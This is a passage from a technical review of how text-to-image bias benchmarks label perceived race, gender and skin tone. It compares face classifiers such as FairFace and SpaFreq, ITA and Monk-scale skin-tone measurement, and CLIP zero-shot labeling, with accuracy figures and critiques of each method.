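| First face | Latino 0.35, East Asian 0.30, Southeast Asian 0.25, Indian 0.10 | Asian 0.55, Latino 0.35, Indian 0.10 |
| Second face | Middle Eastern 0.40, White 0.30, Latino 0.20, Indian 0.10 | White 0.50, Latino 0.33, Indian 0.17 |

The conversion improves the first label. FairFace's most probable category was Latino, but the two Asian categories together had more than half of the probability. Adding their probabilities before choosing the maximum uses that information, and it removes the distinction between the two Asian categories, which the classifier handles badly.

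The second face's label changes from Middle Eastern to White, and its probability of being White rises from 0.30 to 0.50, although the picture is the same. The label changes because the rule forces a choice among categories that don't fit, and White already had the highest probability of those remaining. Rescaling raises that probability but doesn't affect which label is chosen. Treating such faces as unlabeled would at least let readers see how often this happens.

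Onoda and colleagues checked the converted labels on 2,500 FairFace validation photographs, 500 from each of their five categories. Accuracy averaged over the categories was 80.5% where the detector found a face, and 75.5% if the 155 photographs without a detected face count as errors. Because the photographs came only from these five categories, they included no Middle Eastern faces, so the test can't show which labels such faces receive.

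Onoda and colleagues also switched to a face-detection version of YOLOv8, a fast object-detection network, because two common types of detector, SCRFD and cascade detectors, missed many faces in portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They accepted any face with a detection confidence of at least 0.30, took the largest one and added a 20% margin. The low threshold makes sense for portraits, which almost certainly contain a face, but it would let in more false detections in a busy scene. Even with this threshold, the detector found no face in 4.4% of the base model's pictures.

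The classifier stayed the same, but a different detector gave it different crops. Two studies that both report "FairFace labels" may therefore disagree on the same pictures, so a benchmark should publish its detector, threshold and margin along with the classifier's name.

### Other face-analysis tools

The open-source DeepFace library estimates race, gender, age and emotion. Yamani and Baslyman used its six race categories, which match FairFace's seven except that East and Southeast Asian are merged. DeepFace estimates age in years, so researchers can choose their own age bands afterward.

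InsightFace and MiVOLO, also open source, estimate gender and age but not race. MiVOLO can use the person's body as well as the face, which helps when someone has turned away. Because the body image includes clothing, the label may depend partly on what men and women wear in the generated images.

In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo tested the gender labels of Face++, a commercial service, on FairFace photographs of adults, with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group. Among the faces it detected, Face++ correctly labeled about 95% of men but only 85% of women, and 77% of Indian women. Their own classifier reached 98%, but they treated that as an upper bound because they had trained it on the same dataset. The Face++ figures may be out of date, since a company can change its service at any time. Kärkkäinen and Joo also note that most commercial providers had stopped offering race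 labels after public incidents involving racial errors.

The photographs used to train a classifier can matter more than its design. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same ResNet-34 network on four datasets and tested each version on the tweets, news and protest images. The table gives the average accuracy of the gender labels.

| Training photographs | Women correct | Men correct |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 108,000 faces | 95.0% | 95.9% |
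| UTKFace, 20,000 faces | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| LFWA+, 13,000 faces from newspapers | 62.0% | 94.3% |
| CelebA, 200,000 celebrity faces | 94.7% | 82.9% |

The classifier trained on LFWA+ often labeled women as men, while the one trained on CelebA made the opposite mistake. On a set with equal numbers of women and men, the LFWA+ classifier would label about 34% of the faces as women, and the CelebA classifier about 56%. A classifier trained on 9,000 FairFace photographs got 92.6% of the gender labels right, compared with 87.0% for the one trained on the much larger CelebA, so dataset size doesn't explain FairFace's advantage.

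### HoloFair's purpose-built classifiers

All of these tools were trained on photographs, and generated faces can have smoother skin, odd lighting or other artifacts. Chen and colleagues therefore built a training set of 119,698 images that includes generated pictures. More than 90,000 of the images come from FairFace and UTKFace, about 2,000 are portraits they collected themselves, and about 20,000 come from eight image generators. Their prompts for the generators covered all 30 combinations of their five races, three age groups and two genders.

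The pictures were relabeled in stages. Software first removed those that matched their prompts poorly or didn't show a single, clearly detected face. Three vision-language models then answered questions about the person's attributes. If all three agreed, or two agreed with enough confidence, their label was kept. The remaining pictures went to two human annotators, with a third to settle disagreements. No human checked the labels kept from the models, so if the three models share a tendency, such as labeling people with long hair as female, the classifier will learn it.

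The classifier is called SpaFreq, short for spatial-frequency, and there is one version for each attribute. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and processes each picture in two forms:

1. The first form is the ordinary color image.
2. The second is a grayscale version split by a wavelet transform, a mathematical operation that separates broad shapes from fine edges and texture. Chen and colleagues keep the broad shapes and the horizontal and vertical details, and discard the diagonal details as noise.

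DINOv2 turns each form into a list of numbers, f_s for the color image and f_w for the wavelet version. SpaFreq joins the two lists after weighting them:

z = [α f_s, (1 − α) f_w]

The weight α starts at 0.5 and changes during training. A small network converts z into category scores. The wavelet version is meant to make skin texture and facial edges easier to detect by separating them from the rest of the picture.

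Chen and colleagues tested SpaFreq on 518 generated pictures that people had labeled by hand, with roughly equal numbers in each category.

| Classifier | Gender | Age | Race | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 92.08% | 93.05% | 90.93% | 77.80% |
| DINO network, color image only | 91.20% | 82.85% | 85.57% | 79.67% |
| SpaFreq without the adjustable weight | 96.78% | 91.12% | 91.89% | 85.33% |
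| SpaFreq | 97.88% | 95.36% | 92.28% | 89.67% |

SpaFreq is clearly better than FairFace at gender, labeling 30 more pictures correctly. For race, the difference is seven pictures out of 518, which may be due to chance. The extra training images seem to matter as much as the design. When Chen and colleagues trained their classifier on the FairFace dataset alone, its race accuracy on the generated pictures fell to 84.79%, below the older FairFace classifier's 90.93%.

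On FairFace's validation photographs, SpaFreq's lead for race is much larger, at 88.67% against 71.17%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because SpaFreq's training set also draws on FairFace, so the photographs come from a familiar source. SpaFreq also chooses among only HoloFair's five race categories, which is an easier task if the FairFace classifier had to choose among its original seven.

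The test pictures also come from generators that Chen and colleagues evaluate in the benchmark, and the training set seems to include pictures from the same eight generators. That makes sense for scoring those eight, but accuracy could be lower on a new generator.

### Portraits and bystanders

Face classifiers are popular for practical reasons. A downloaded copy of FairFace always gives the same face crop the same label, and nobody has to decide how to word a question. Another researcher can use the same labeler to score a new generator years later. Classifiers also take little compute to run, which matters when a benchmark like HoloFair needs 15,000 pictures per generator. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on a single consumer graphics card.

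Cropping also keeps most of the clothing and background from influencing the label. But a repeatable classifier also repeats its mistakes, so if it labels one in eight East Asian men as women, generating more pictures won't remove the error.

Luo and colleagues decided against face classifiers for BiasIG, arguing that models like the ResNet version of FairFace can't identify which person the prompt asked for and so confuse the main subject with people in the background. A face classifier processes only faces, so it can't connect the word "nurse" with the person in scrubs as a vision-language model can. The objection is plausible, but Luo and colleagues don't include a face classifier in their accuracy comparison, so they give no figure for how often the confusion happens. They also trained their own labeler further on 195,028 FairFace images (presumably counting both croppings of each photograph),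 so it has learned from the same crowd workers' judgments as the FairFace classifier.

Taking the largest face, as Onoda and colleagues do, partly answers the objection, because the subject's face is nearly always the largest in a portrait with a few people in the background. But if a surgeon has turned away and the patient faces the camera, the rule labels the patient instead. It also doesn't work for group prompts, such as OpenAI's "three construction workers", where every face should count.

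Benchmarks mostly avoid these cases by using prompts for portraits. Onoda and colleagues prompt for "a photo of the face of" someone in a given occupation, and HoloFair uses prompts for close-ups and headshots. Yamani and Baslyman tried prompts with and without the words "photo face" and analyzed only the pictures from prompts that included those words, because they were clearer.

This makes labeling easier, but it can change the result. Onoda and colleagues tested the same 200 occupations with other wordings and scored the race labels from FairFace on a scale where 1 means equal shares. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.49 with the original prompt, 0.33 for "a professional headshot" and 0.56 for "a candid photo" of the person at work. Some of that spread may come from the classifier making different errors on different kinds of picture. The rest would mean the generator produces a different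 mix of people in portraits than in everyday scenes, so results from a portrait-only benchmark wouldn't apply to both.

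## How is skin tone measured from an image?

*DALL-Eval* (2022), an early text-to-image benchmark, originally labeled people by race. Cho, Zala and Bansal replaced those labels with skin tone measurements when they revised it. They gave the usual reason, that race is a social category. Another reason is that skin tone can vary among people given the same race label. Software labeled nearly everyone in Balestri's pictures White, but for the prompt "a person" the average tone was 5.1 for Gemini and 3.5 for GPT on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10.

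Race labels can also reveal a bias that skin tone measurements miss. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested three generators with 150 prompts naming an occupation, a place or a surname. The racial mix in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's images differed most from US census shares, but its images also had the widest range of skin tones. A benchmark that recorded only tone would have ranked it as the most diverse of the three.

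### Two scales and an angle

The Fitzpatrick scale runs from Type I, which "burns easily, never tans", to Type VI, which "never burns, tans profusely". It began with four types, and Fitzpatrick added the two darkest later. A picture doesn't show how easily someone burns, so a benchmark that reports Fitzpatrick types sorts people by skin color.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk scale to describe how skin looks, using ten tones that each have a reference color. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), which Monk co-wrote, favors ten tones as a compromise. The Fitzpatrick scale has too few dark types, and raters struggle to tell neighboring shades apart on an older 36-shade chart.

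Software usually starts from CIELAB, a color system designed to match how people see color differences. It describes a color by its lightness L\*, its position between green and red a\*, and its position between blue and yellow b\*. The individual typology angle (ITA) combines two of these:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180 / π

As *True to Tone?* (2026) explains, a higher angle means lighter skin, and dark skin can have a negative angle. Researchers often divide the angles into six classes. The next table uses made-up colors to show how lighting affects the result.

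| Face | L\* | b\* | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin, even light | 65 | 18 | 40° |
| Same face in shadow | 55 | 18 | 16° |
| Same face in warm light | 65 | 25 | 31° |
| Dark skin, even light | 35 | 15 | −45° |
| Same face in warm light | 35 | 20 | −37° |

Shadow makes the light face measure darker. Yellowish light makes the light face measure darker and the dark face measure lighter. Lighting can have a much larger effect than this. Matias, Lobo and colleagues note in *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) that someone with the darkest Monk tone can look like a 3 under intense light.

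ITA also ignores a\*, so two faces that differ only in redness get the same ITA. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes the hue angle, another measure from cosmetics research, which captures gradations of color that ITA misses.

### DALL-Eval's procedure

The simplest use of the angle is to crop the face, compute its ITA and look up the matching type, as in *Who Defines Fairness?*. Cho and colleagues add a correction for lighting:

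1. FAN, a network that locates facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, finds the face, and the software crops the picture around it.
2. A model called TRUST estimates the light in the scene and the skin's albedo, which is the color of its surface with the effect of the light removed.
3. The software computes the ITA from the albedo.
4. It assigns the closest of the ten Monk tones.

Cho and colleagues generated nine pictures per prompt from 252 prompts with each of three models. The average tone was 5.19 for minDALL-E, 5.13 for Karlo and 5.14 for Stable Diffusion. The mean absolute deviation from equal shares was about 0.17 for all three, close to the maximum of 0.18, at which everyone would have the same tone. They concluded that the models mostly produce tones 5 and 6 and rarely produce very light or very dark skin.

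*DALL-Eval*'s own accuracy test casts doubt on part of that conclusion. Two annotators, trained on example photographs for the Monk scale, rated 78 pictures from Stable Diffusion. The table compares their ratings with the results of four automatic methods.

| How the method finds skin | How it measures color | Exact match | Within one tone | Within three tones | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
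| Color rules | average RGB | 0% | 9.2% | 56.9% | 3.03 tones |
| Segmentation network | average RGB | 1.5% | 10.8% | 61.5% | 2.97 tones |
| Face crop | average RGB | 0% | 8.5% | 66.1% | 2.93 tones |
| Face crop | ITA of albedo | 3.4% | 25.4% | 94.9% | 2.25 tones |

The lighting correction helps, but picking one of the ten tones at random would give an exact match 10% of the time. If the procedure assigned a 5 to nearly everyone in these pictures, as its averages suggest, the annotators must have rated very few people a 5. Most of their ratings would lie between 2 and 8. That fits the claim that extreme tones are rare, but the cluster at 5 and 6 seems to come more from the measurement than from the generator.

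*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible cause. The Monk reference colors are unevenly spaced in RGB, the red, green and blue values that make up a digital picture. Tones 5 and 6 cover the largest part of that space, so a method that picks the nearest color chooses them too often. This explanation applies directly to the RGB methods in the table, but it may not fully explain the results of the final procedure because the spacing is different for the ITA.

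Schumann and colleagues tried RGB matching on photographs of 19 people whose skin tones Monk had rated. The skin detector picked up background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark-skinned ones. The results were still inaccurate when they drew boxes around bare skin by hand, so better skin detection alone wouldn't fix the method. They advise against using RGB matching for Monk labels. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) adds that the Monk scale's reference colors come from uncalibrated lighting, which makes an exact color match less meaningful.

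### INFELM's trained classifier

Jin and colleagues at TikTok trained a classifier instead of looking for the nearest color. It first restricts the picture to the face, then separates skin from everything else with Otsu's method, which automatically finds a threshold that splits pixels into two groups. It applies this method in YCbCr and HSV, two color systems that separate brightness from hue. The classifier then keeps the 15 dominant skin colors and the area each one covers instead of averaging the pixels, so a shadow on one cheek doesn't blend into the rest of the face.

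A second network supplies information about facial structure, which the final classifier combines with the skin colors. Jin and colleagues trained this network on generated faces from six ancestry groups, including European, African and South Asian, in dim, natural and bright light. They say they used the groups only to ensure a diverse training set. However, the network learned to tell the groups apart, so the classifier could assign different tones to two people with identical skin because their features suggest different ancestry. This may improve accuracy, but it brings race back into a measurement that many researchers chose in order to avoid race.

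INFELM's advertised precision gain of "at least 16.04%" is over the method in HEIM, an earlier benchmark that averages skin pixels and picks the nearest Monk color. Precision is the share of images given a label for which that label is correct. On a 292-image test set of public photographs labeled only white, brown or black, INFELM scored 0.8687 and HEIM 0.7083, a difference of 16.04 percentage points.

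INFELM's lead over HEIM's method is larger on TikTok's internal set of generated faces with Monk labels, where INFELM scores 0.90 and HEIM's method 0.36, counting any answer within one tone as correct. INFELM was trained on other pictures from both datasets and HEIM's method wasn't, so part of the lead may come from learning how those annotators rate skin. Jin and colleagues didn't compare INFELM with DALL-Eval's procedure.

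They then used the classifier on images from nine generators. They sorted the ten Monk tones into five groups of two and set an equal share of people in each group as the target. Their bias score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means everyone falls into one group. Skin-tone scores ranged from 0.435 for Openjourney v4 to 0.806 for RealisticVision v6.0, all above their fairness limit of 0.2. DALL-E 3 had the lowest gender bias, at 0.360, but scored 0.594 for skin tone.

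Jin and colleagues also checked whether images matched prompts that specified a group. The average error was 3% for gender and 67% for skin tone. They attribute the skin tone errors to poor descriptions of skin in the generators' training captions. But their example prompts include "an Asian firefighter", which has no single correct skin tone, so some of the 67% may come from translating race words into skin tones.

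### Nano Banana and GPT Image

Balestri's February 2026 study corrects the colors without a trained lighting model. The software evens out local contrast in lightness, then blends the result equally with the original picture. It then treats the brightest pixels in the background as white and adjusts the whole picture to match. Using only the background to set white keeps the software from treating warm-toned skin as a color cast. If the person were in front of a bright yellow wall, however, the software would take the yellow as white and make the skin too blue.

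The software then maps 468 points on the face and removes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It sorts the remaining pixels into four color clusters and averages the largest clusters, using as many as it needs to cover at least 36% of the skin. This limits the influence of glare and deep shadow. It matches the average to the nearest reference color on each of the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and PERLA, an 11-point scale on which higher numbers are lighter. Balestri inspected the corrected pictures but reports no comparison with human tone ratings.

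The table gives the results for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (better known as Nano Banana) and GPT Image 1.5. Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT | Mean Monk tone, Gemini | Mean Monk tone, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% | 4.16 | 3.50 |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% | 5.14 | 3.52 |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% | 4.46 | 3.85 |
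| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% | 4.49 | 3.42 |

The people Gemini generated had darker skin on average for every prompt, and the difference was in the same direction on all three scales. Some of the gap may come from the skin tones the generators give women and men, because the generators differ in which gender they produce more often.

Balestri found that women's skin measured darker than men's and suggests makeup as a partial explanation. Many of the women wore blush or warm-toned contouring on their cheeks, which the software counts as skin, while men more often appeared in flat, cool light. GPT's averages don't fully fit this explanation, since the prompt "someone" produced by far the most women and also the lightest average tone. Makeup could still explain some of the difference between women and men in pictures from the same prompt.

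Prompt details other than skin tone can change the skin tone in the generated image. In *TrueSkin* (2025), adding braided hair to prompts for FLUX.1-dev tended to produce darker skin, even when the prompt asked for pale skin. Two benchmarks could therefore get different averages from the same generator, even if both labeled skin tone perfectly, because their prompts mention different hairstyles or clothes.

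### How far people disagree

Human raters are better than simple pixel methods at accounting for lighting. Schumann and colleagues collected 25 ratings per picture, five each from raters in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. The median rating was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. On average, the median differed from Monk's rating by 0.78 tones in both good and poor light.

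Individual raters vary more than the median suggests. When Matias and colleagues had three people rate 1,000 individuals from face datasets, pairs of raters chose the same Monk tone only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one tone 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was still 0.935. It was high partly because the sample included 100 people for each tone, and raters don't confuse distant tones such as 2 and 9. Alpha would probably be lower for a generator whose people all fall between tones 3 and 5.

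Where raters live also affects how they rate skin tone. Schumann and colleagues asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to rate the same portraits. For one person whom Monk rated a 6, the Indian photographers tended to choose 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. The larger study also found consistent regional differences. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten raters per difficult picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. If all of a benchmark's raters come from one country, its ratings could be slightly too light or too dark for every generator.

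In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 165 people mark a range of possible skin tones for each picture. Raters agreed more on portraits than on close-ups of skin, perhaps because a face gives clues about race. If so, some of their agreement on skin tone is agreement about race, a problem that INFELM's facial features also raise. The raters' own skin tone had no significant effect, but 78% of them were White, so the study had little chance of finding one.

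Barrett and colleagues also reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used skin-tone labels. Only nine described their labeling process, reported the distribution of tones and analyzed uncertainty. Four used racial terms as tone categories, including one with a category called "Asian-skin".

### Grouping the tones

Many benchmarks merge the tones into broader groups before publishing, as Google did with the four groups in *Imagen 3*. Suppose a generator produces 100 people, and the counts at Monk tones 1 to 10 are 5, 15, 25, 25, 15, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The table groups these people in four ways.

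| Grouping | Shares, lightest to darkest | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tones | 5, 15, 25, 25, 15, 8, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.81 |
| Five groups, as in INFELM | 20, 50, 23, 6, 1 | 0.76 |
| Four groups, as in *Imagen 3* | 45, 48, 6, 1 | 0.67 |
| Three groups: 1–4, 5–7, 8–10 | 70, 27, 3 | 0.64 |

The lightest group contains 20%, 45% or 70% of the people, depending on where the cutoff is set. The cutoff also matters in real data, as Balestri's Fitzpatrick results show. If "light" means Types I and II, it covers 92% of the people GPT generates and 55% of those Gemini generates, a gap of 37 percentage points. Including Type III raises the shares to nearly 100% and 85% and narrows the gap to 15 points.

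Grouping can also magnify small errors. If a labeler rated everyone in the example one tone too dark, the share in the lightest of the four *Imagen 3* groups would fall from 45% to 20%. The labeler would still score 100% on within-one-tone accuracy, which INFELM and many annotation studies use. A benchmark that groups tones needs to report whether its labeler tends to rate skin too light or too dark.

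Researchers can avoid the cut-offs by keeping the color measurements continuous. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) does this and reports ΔE, a measure of color difference with known thresholds for visible differences. Lighting and makeup still affect the measurements, but a one-tone error can no longer move a quarter of the people into another group.

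## How does CLIP assign labels from text descriptions?

A researcher sets up CLIP as a labeler by writing one description per category, whereas a face classifier can only output the categories in its training data. Setting up CLIP this way takes no further training and no labeled faces, which helps explain why several benchmarks from 2022 and 2023 used it.

### Matching pictures with sentences

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One of CLIP's two networks turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length.

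CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 picture-text pairs. Training adjusted both networks so that each picture's vector pointed in a similar direction to its own text's vector and away from the vectors of the other 32,767 texts. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

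CLIP learned to associate pictures with words like "woman" from the text people put next to pictures online, rather than from a list of which pictures showed women. Its labels and FairFace's both record perceived attributes, but FairFace predicts which category crowd workers would choose for a face, while CLIP measures how well a picture fits a sentence, based on the captions people write.

To label a generated picture, a benchmark computes its cosine similarity to each description and takes the description with the highest value. The softmax function, which face classifiers also use, turns the similarities into probabilities:

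p_k = exp(γ s_k) / Σ_j exp(γ s_j)

Here s_k is the similarity to description k, and γ is a scale factor that CLIP learned during training, capped at 100. The scale factor matters because two descriptions that differ by one word usually have nearly the same similarity to a picture. The next table uses made-up similarities and a γ of 100.

| Picture | Similarity to "a photo of a male" | Similarity to "a photo of a female" | Probability of male |
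|---|---|---|---|
| Clear portrait of a man | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Surgeon in a mask | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Empty taxi | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The picture of the taxi fits both descriptions badly, but it gets a more confident label than the picture of the surgeon because the softmax function uses only the difference between the similarities. A high probability therefore doesn't mean that the picture shows a man, or even a person.

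### The descriptions are the category set

CLIP labeling always returns one of the descriptions it is given, so whoever writes the descriptions chooses the categories. Adding a description can change the labels of pictures that were already labeled. If a researcher adds "a photo of a person with an uncertain gender", and the masked surgeon's similarity to it is 0.245, the probabilities become 0.33 for male, 0.12 for female and 0.55 for uncertain, and the surgeon's label changes from male to uncertain.

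Wan and colleagues found that most studies of gender bias don't consider how generators depict non-binary people. Adding a third gender category to CLIP takes only one more sentence, whereas a face classifier would need new training data, so limiting CLIP to two genders is a choice. The third sentence might not work well, though, because CLIP would match it to pictures that resemble those with similar captions online, and these could reflect a stereotype of how non-binary people look.

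### ENTIGEN's three descriptions

Bansal and colleagues used two rounds of matching for ENTIGEN in 2022. They first removed every picture that was closer to "a photo of an object" than to "a photo of a person". They then compared the remaining pictures with three descriptions:

- "A photo of a person who looks like a man"
- "A photo of a person who looks like a woman"
- "A photo of a person with an uncertain gender"

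The words "looks like" suit a measure of perceived gender. The third description is less successful at catching doubtful cases, because CLIP treats it as a caption like any other. A blurry figure that fits "man" and "woman" equally well is labeled uncertain only if it fits the third description even better, while a clear picture of an androgynous person might fit that description best. ENTIGEN excludes pictures labeled uncertain from its score.

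CLIP's labels matched those of human raters 78–85% of the time for gender and 67–78% of the time for skin color (light or dark), so Bansal and colleagues kept CLIP only for gender.

The main experiment tested whether adding a sentence about equality to a prompt makes the pictures more diverse. The table gives the difference scores for minDALL-E, an early open generator.

| Prompt | CLIP labels, 25 professions | Human labels, 2 professions |
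|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a [profession]" | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| with "if all individuals can be a [profession] irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| with "if all genders can be a [profession]" | 0.87 | 0.38 |

By CLIP's labels, the first added sentence helped and the second made things worse, while the human labels showed the opposite. This isn't a clean comparison of the labelers, because the human raters saw only images of police officers and doctors. Still, the two sets of labels would lead to different recommendations about which sentence to add.

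### HEIM's gender measure

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested 26 generators for their benchmark HEIM, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. To measure gender bias, HEIM uses CLIP with two descriptions, "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". It labels eight pictures for each prompt and calculates how far the share labeled female is from 0.5. With only eight pictures per prompt, an unbiased generator would still average about 0.14 by chance.

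HEIM's description of the measure includes no label besides male and female, and no filter to remove pictures without a person. This could favor generators that draw people badly. If a figure is too malformed for anyone to tell its gender, CLIP still labels it male or female, and effectively random labels move the score toward balance.

minDALL-E came out as the least gender-biased of the 26 generators, but it ranked third from the bottom for matching its prompts. In ENTIGEN, human raters judged an average of only 4 of minDALL-E's pictures per profession to be good, against 8.5 for Stable Diffusion. A good picture had to show a recognizable person and fit the prompt. Some of minDALL-E's apparent fairness may therefore come from pictures that had no clear gender. Lee and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the pictures on five qualities, such as photorealism and originality, but gender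 wasn't one of them, so these ratings can't settle the question.

The two benchmarks also disagree about DALL-E mini, another early generator. HEIM ranks it second for low gender bias, well ahead of Stable Diffusion 1.4. ENTIGEN reverses that order and rates DALL-E mini as more biased, with difference scores for professions, based on CLIP's labels, of 0.90 for DALL-E mini and 0.84 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The benchmarks use different prompts, filters and descriptions, and the published figures don't show which of these is responsible. Measuring two scores with CLIP therefore doesn't by itself make them comparable.

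### Labeled photographs in place of text

A researcher can also use CLIP without writing any descriptions. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, took photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race. They worked in three steps:

1. They ran the photographs of each group through CLIP's image network. For race, they used 100 photographs each of White, Black and Asian people. For gender, they used 75 of men and 75 of women, with equal numbers from each race.
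2. They averaged the vectors within each group, which gave one reference vector per category.
3. They gave each generated picture the category whose reference vector was closest.

The test used 100 Stable Diffusion pictures for each of ten occupations. CLIP placed 99% of the pictures of software developers closest to the photographs of White people, while 56% of US software developers identified as White. It placed all the pictures of housekeepers, nurses and flight attendants closest to the photographs of women.

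This method doesn't depend on the wording of a description, but it does depend on the choice of photographs. The people in them all had neutral expressions, for example, and smiling faces would have given a different average. There are also only three categories, so a generated person who looks Latino has to count as White, Black or Asian, and Bianchi and colleagues reported only the split between White and non-White. The people in the reference photographs stated their own identities, but the label for a generated person records only a resemblance to them.

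The nearest-vector rule, like the softmax function, always assigns a label, even to a picture with no person in it. About 20% of the pictures for "taxi driver" showed only a taxi, and Bianchi and colleagues had to remove them by hand.

Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text network to process prompts. Bianchi and colleagues treat this overlap as an advantage because their labels then show how the generator itself represents people. It is a weakness in a benchmark meant to measure how people would perceive the pictures, because if CLIP links "nurse" too closely with women, that link could affect both the picture and its label.

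### A 90% cut-off

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with the photographs in its training data. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, and used a face detector to remove every picture that didn't show exactly one face. They labeled the rest with CLIP and counted only pictures with a gender probability of at least 0.9. With a γ of 100, that cut-off requires a gap of about 0.022 between the two similarities, so it would remove both the surgeon and the taxi in the table of made-up similarities.

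To check the labels, Seshadri and colleagues showed 200 randomly chosen pictures to seven people. CLIP matched the majority answer for 98% of the pictures. This is much higher than the 78–85% in ENTIGEN, but the task was probably easier, because the sample included real photographs as well as generated pictures, and the two filters, a face detector and a strict cut-off, were designed to remove doubtful cases. The 98% therefore applies only to CLIP used with these filters. It doesn't apply to HEIM, which seems to have used neither.

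The paper doesn't give the descriptions that CLIP compared, which makes the labels hard to reproduce. Seshadri and colleagues were somewhat cautious about using CLIP to evaluate Stable Diffusion. They used a separate language model to find training captions that resembled their prompts, so that biases in Stable Diffusion's own text network wouldn't influence the choice. They still used CLIP to label gender and justified this with the human check.

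The main comparison, between training photographs and generated pictures, is less exposed to labeling errors than a single bias score would be, because CLIP labeled both sets. Subtracting one set's result from the other's mostly cancels an error that affects both equally, but it would not cancel a tendency to mislabel only generated faces.

### Averaging several phrasings

When CLIP assigns a label from a single sentence, a small change in wording can change the label. A prompt ensemble reduces this risk by averaging several phrasings of the same category. Onoda and colleagues use one in MultiMaxPO, their method for training generators to produce more diverse people. Their race ensemble contains 34 phrasings. They chose CLIP for training because the pictures at that stage are rough, and a face detector may find no face in them.

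| Category | Phrasings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8 | "a photo of a light-skinned European person" |
| Black | 8 | "a photo of an African American person" |
| Asian | 6 | "a photo of a Southeast Asian person" |
| Indian | 6 | "a photo of a Bangladeshi person" |
| Latino | 6 | "a photo of a Latin American person" |

CLIP turns each phrasing into a vector. The software scales every vector to length 1, averages those in the same category, and scales the average back to length 1. The result represents the category in the softmax formula. Onoda and colleagues use one description per gender, "A photo of a male" and "A photo of a female". They multiply the race and gender probabilities to get the probability of a combination such as "Latino woman".

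They chose the phrasings using 250 labeled FairFace photographs per race, then tested CLIP with those phrasings on the same photographs as the FairFace classifier, 500 per race. CLIP's balanced accuracy, which gives each race equal weight, was 0.767. The classifier's was 0.805, or 0.755 if missed faces count as errors. CLIP avoids this problem because it doesn't need a face detector.

CLIP was much less accurate for White faces than for the other four races, where its accuracy averaged 83%. It labeled only 258 of the 500 White faces correctly and labeled 212 as Latino.

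Onoda and colleagues don't explain the error, but it may occur because people writing captions tend to mention what they find unusual. In Stable Diffusion's training data, for example, Seshadri and colleagues found that 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If captions also rarely describe someone as White, CLIP's training data would contain few examples that pair the word with ordinary photographs of White people. The phrasings with "European" might not help much with a dark-haired person who could pass for either.

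### What a "Latino" share from CLIP means

If a generator drew only people whom human raters see as White, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them as on the FairFace photographs, the benchmark would label 52% of them White, 42% Latino and 6% as other groups. The error is largest for generators that draw mostly White people, which are the most important ones for a benchmark to identify.

It also raises the overall score. Onoda and colleagues use a Fairness Score,

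F = 1 − Σ|p_k − 1/K| / (2(1 − 1/K))

where p_k is the share of category k and K is the number of categories. The score is 0 when every picture gets the same label and 1 when all shares are equal. The all-White generator should get 0, but CLIP's labels would give it 0.325. For comparison, CLIP's labels gave the real generator FLUX.1-dev a score of 0.331. FLUX.1-dev isn't necessarily that extreme, since FairFace's labels gave it 0.387, but the score from CLIP alone can't rule it out.

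Onoda and colleagues sensibly decline to draw conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino labels alone, and they report FairFace's race shares instead. Those shares are also uncertain, because their three labelers, including a vision-language model, all agreed on only 14–26% of the pictures that FairFace labeled Indian or Latino, compared with 53–80% for the other three races.

The error could also affect training, because MultiMaxPO rewards a generator according to CLIP's scores. A picture of a White person with a high Latino score could earn the reward meant for a picture of a Latino person. After training, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images that FairFace labeled Latino rose from 24% to 31%, making Latino the largest group, while the Black share rose only from 3% to 8%. This would fit a reward for Latino faces that is too easy to earn, though other explanations are possible.

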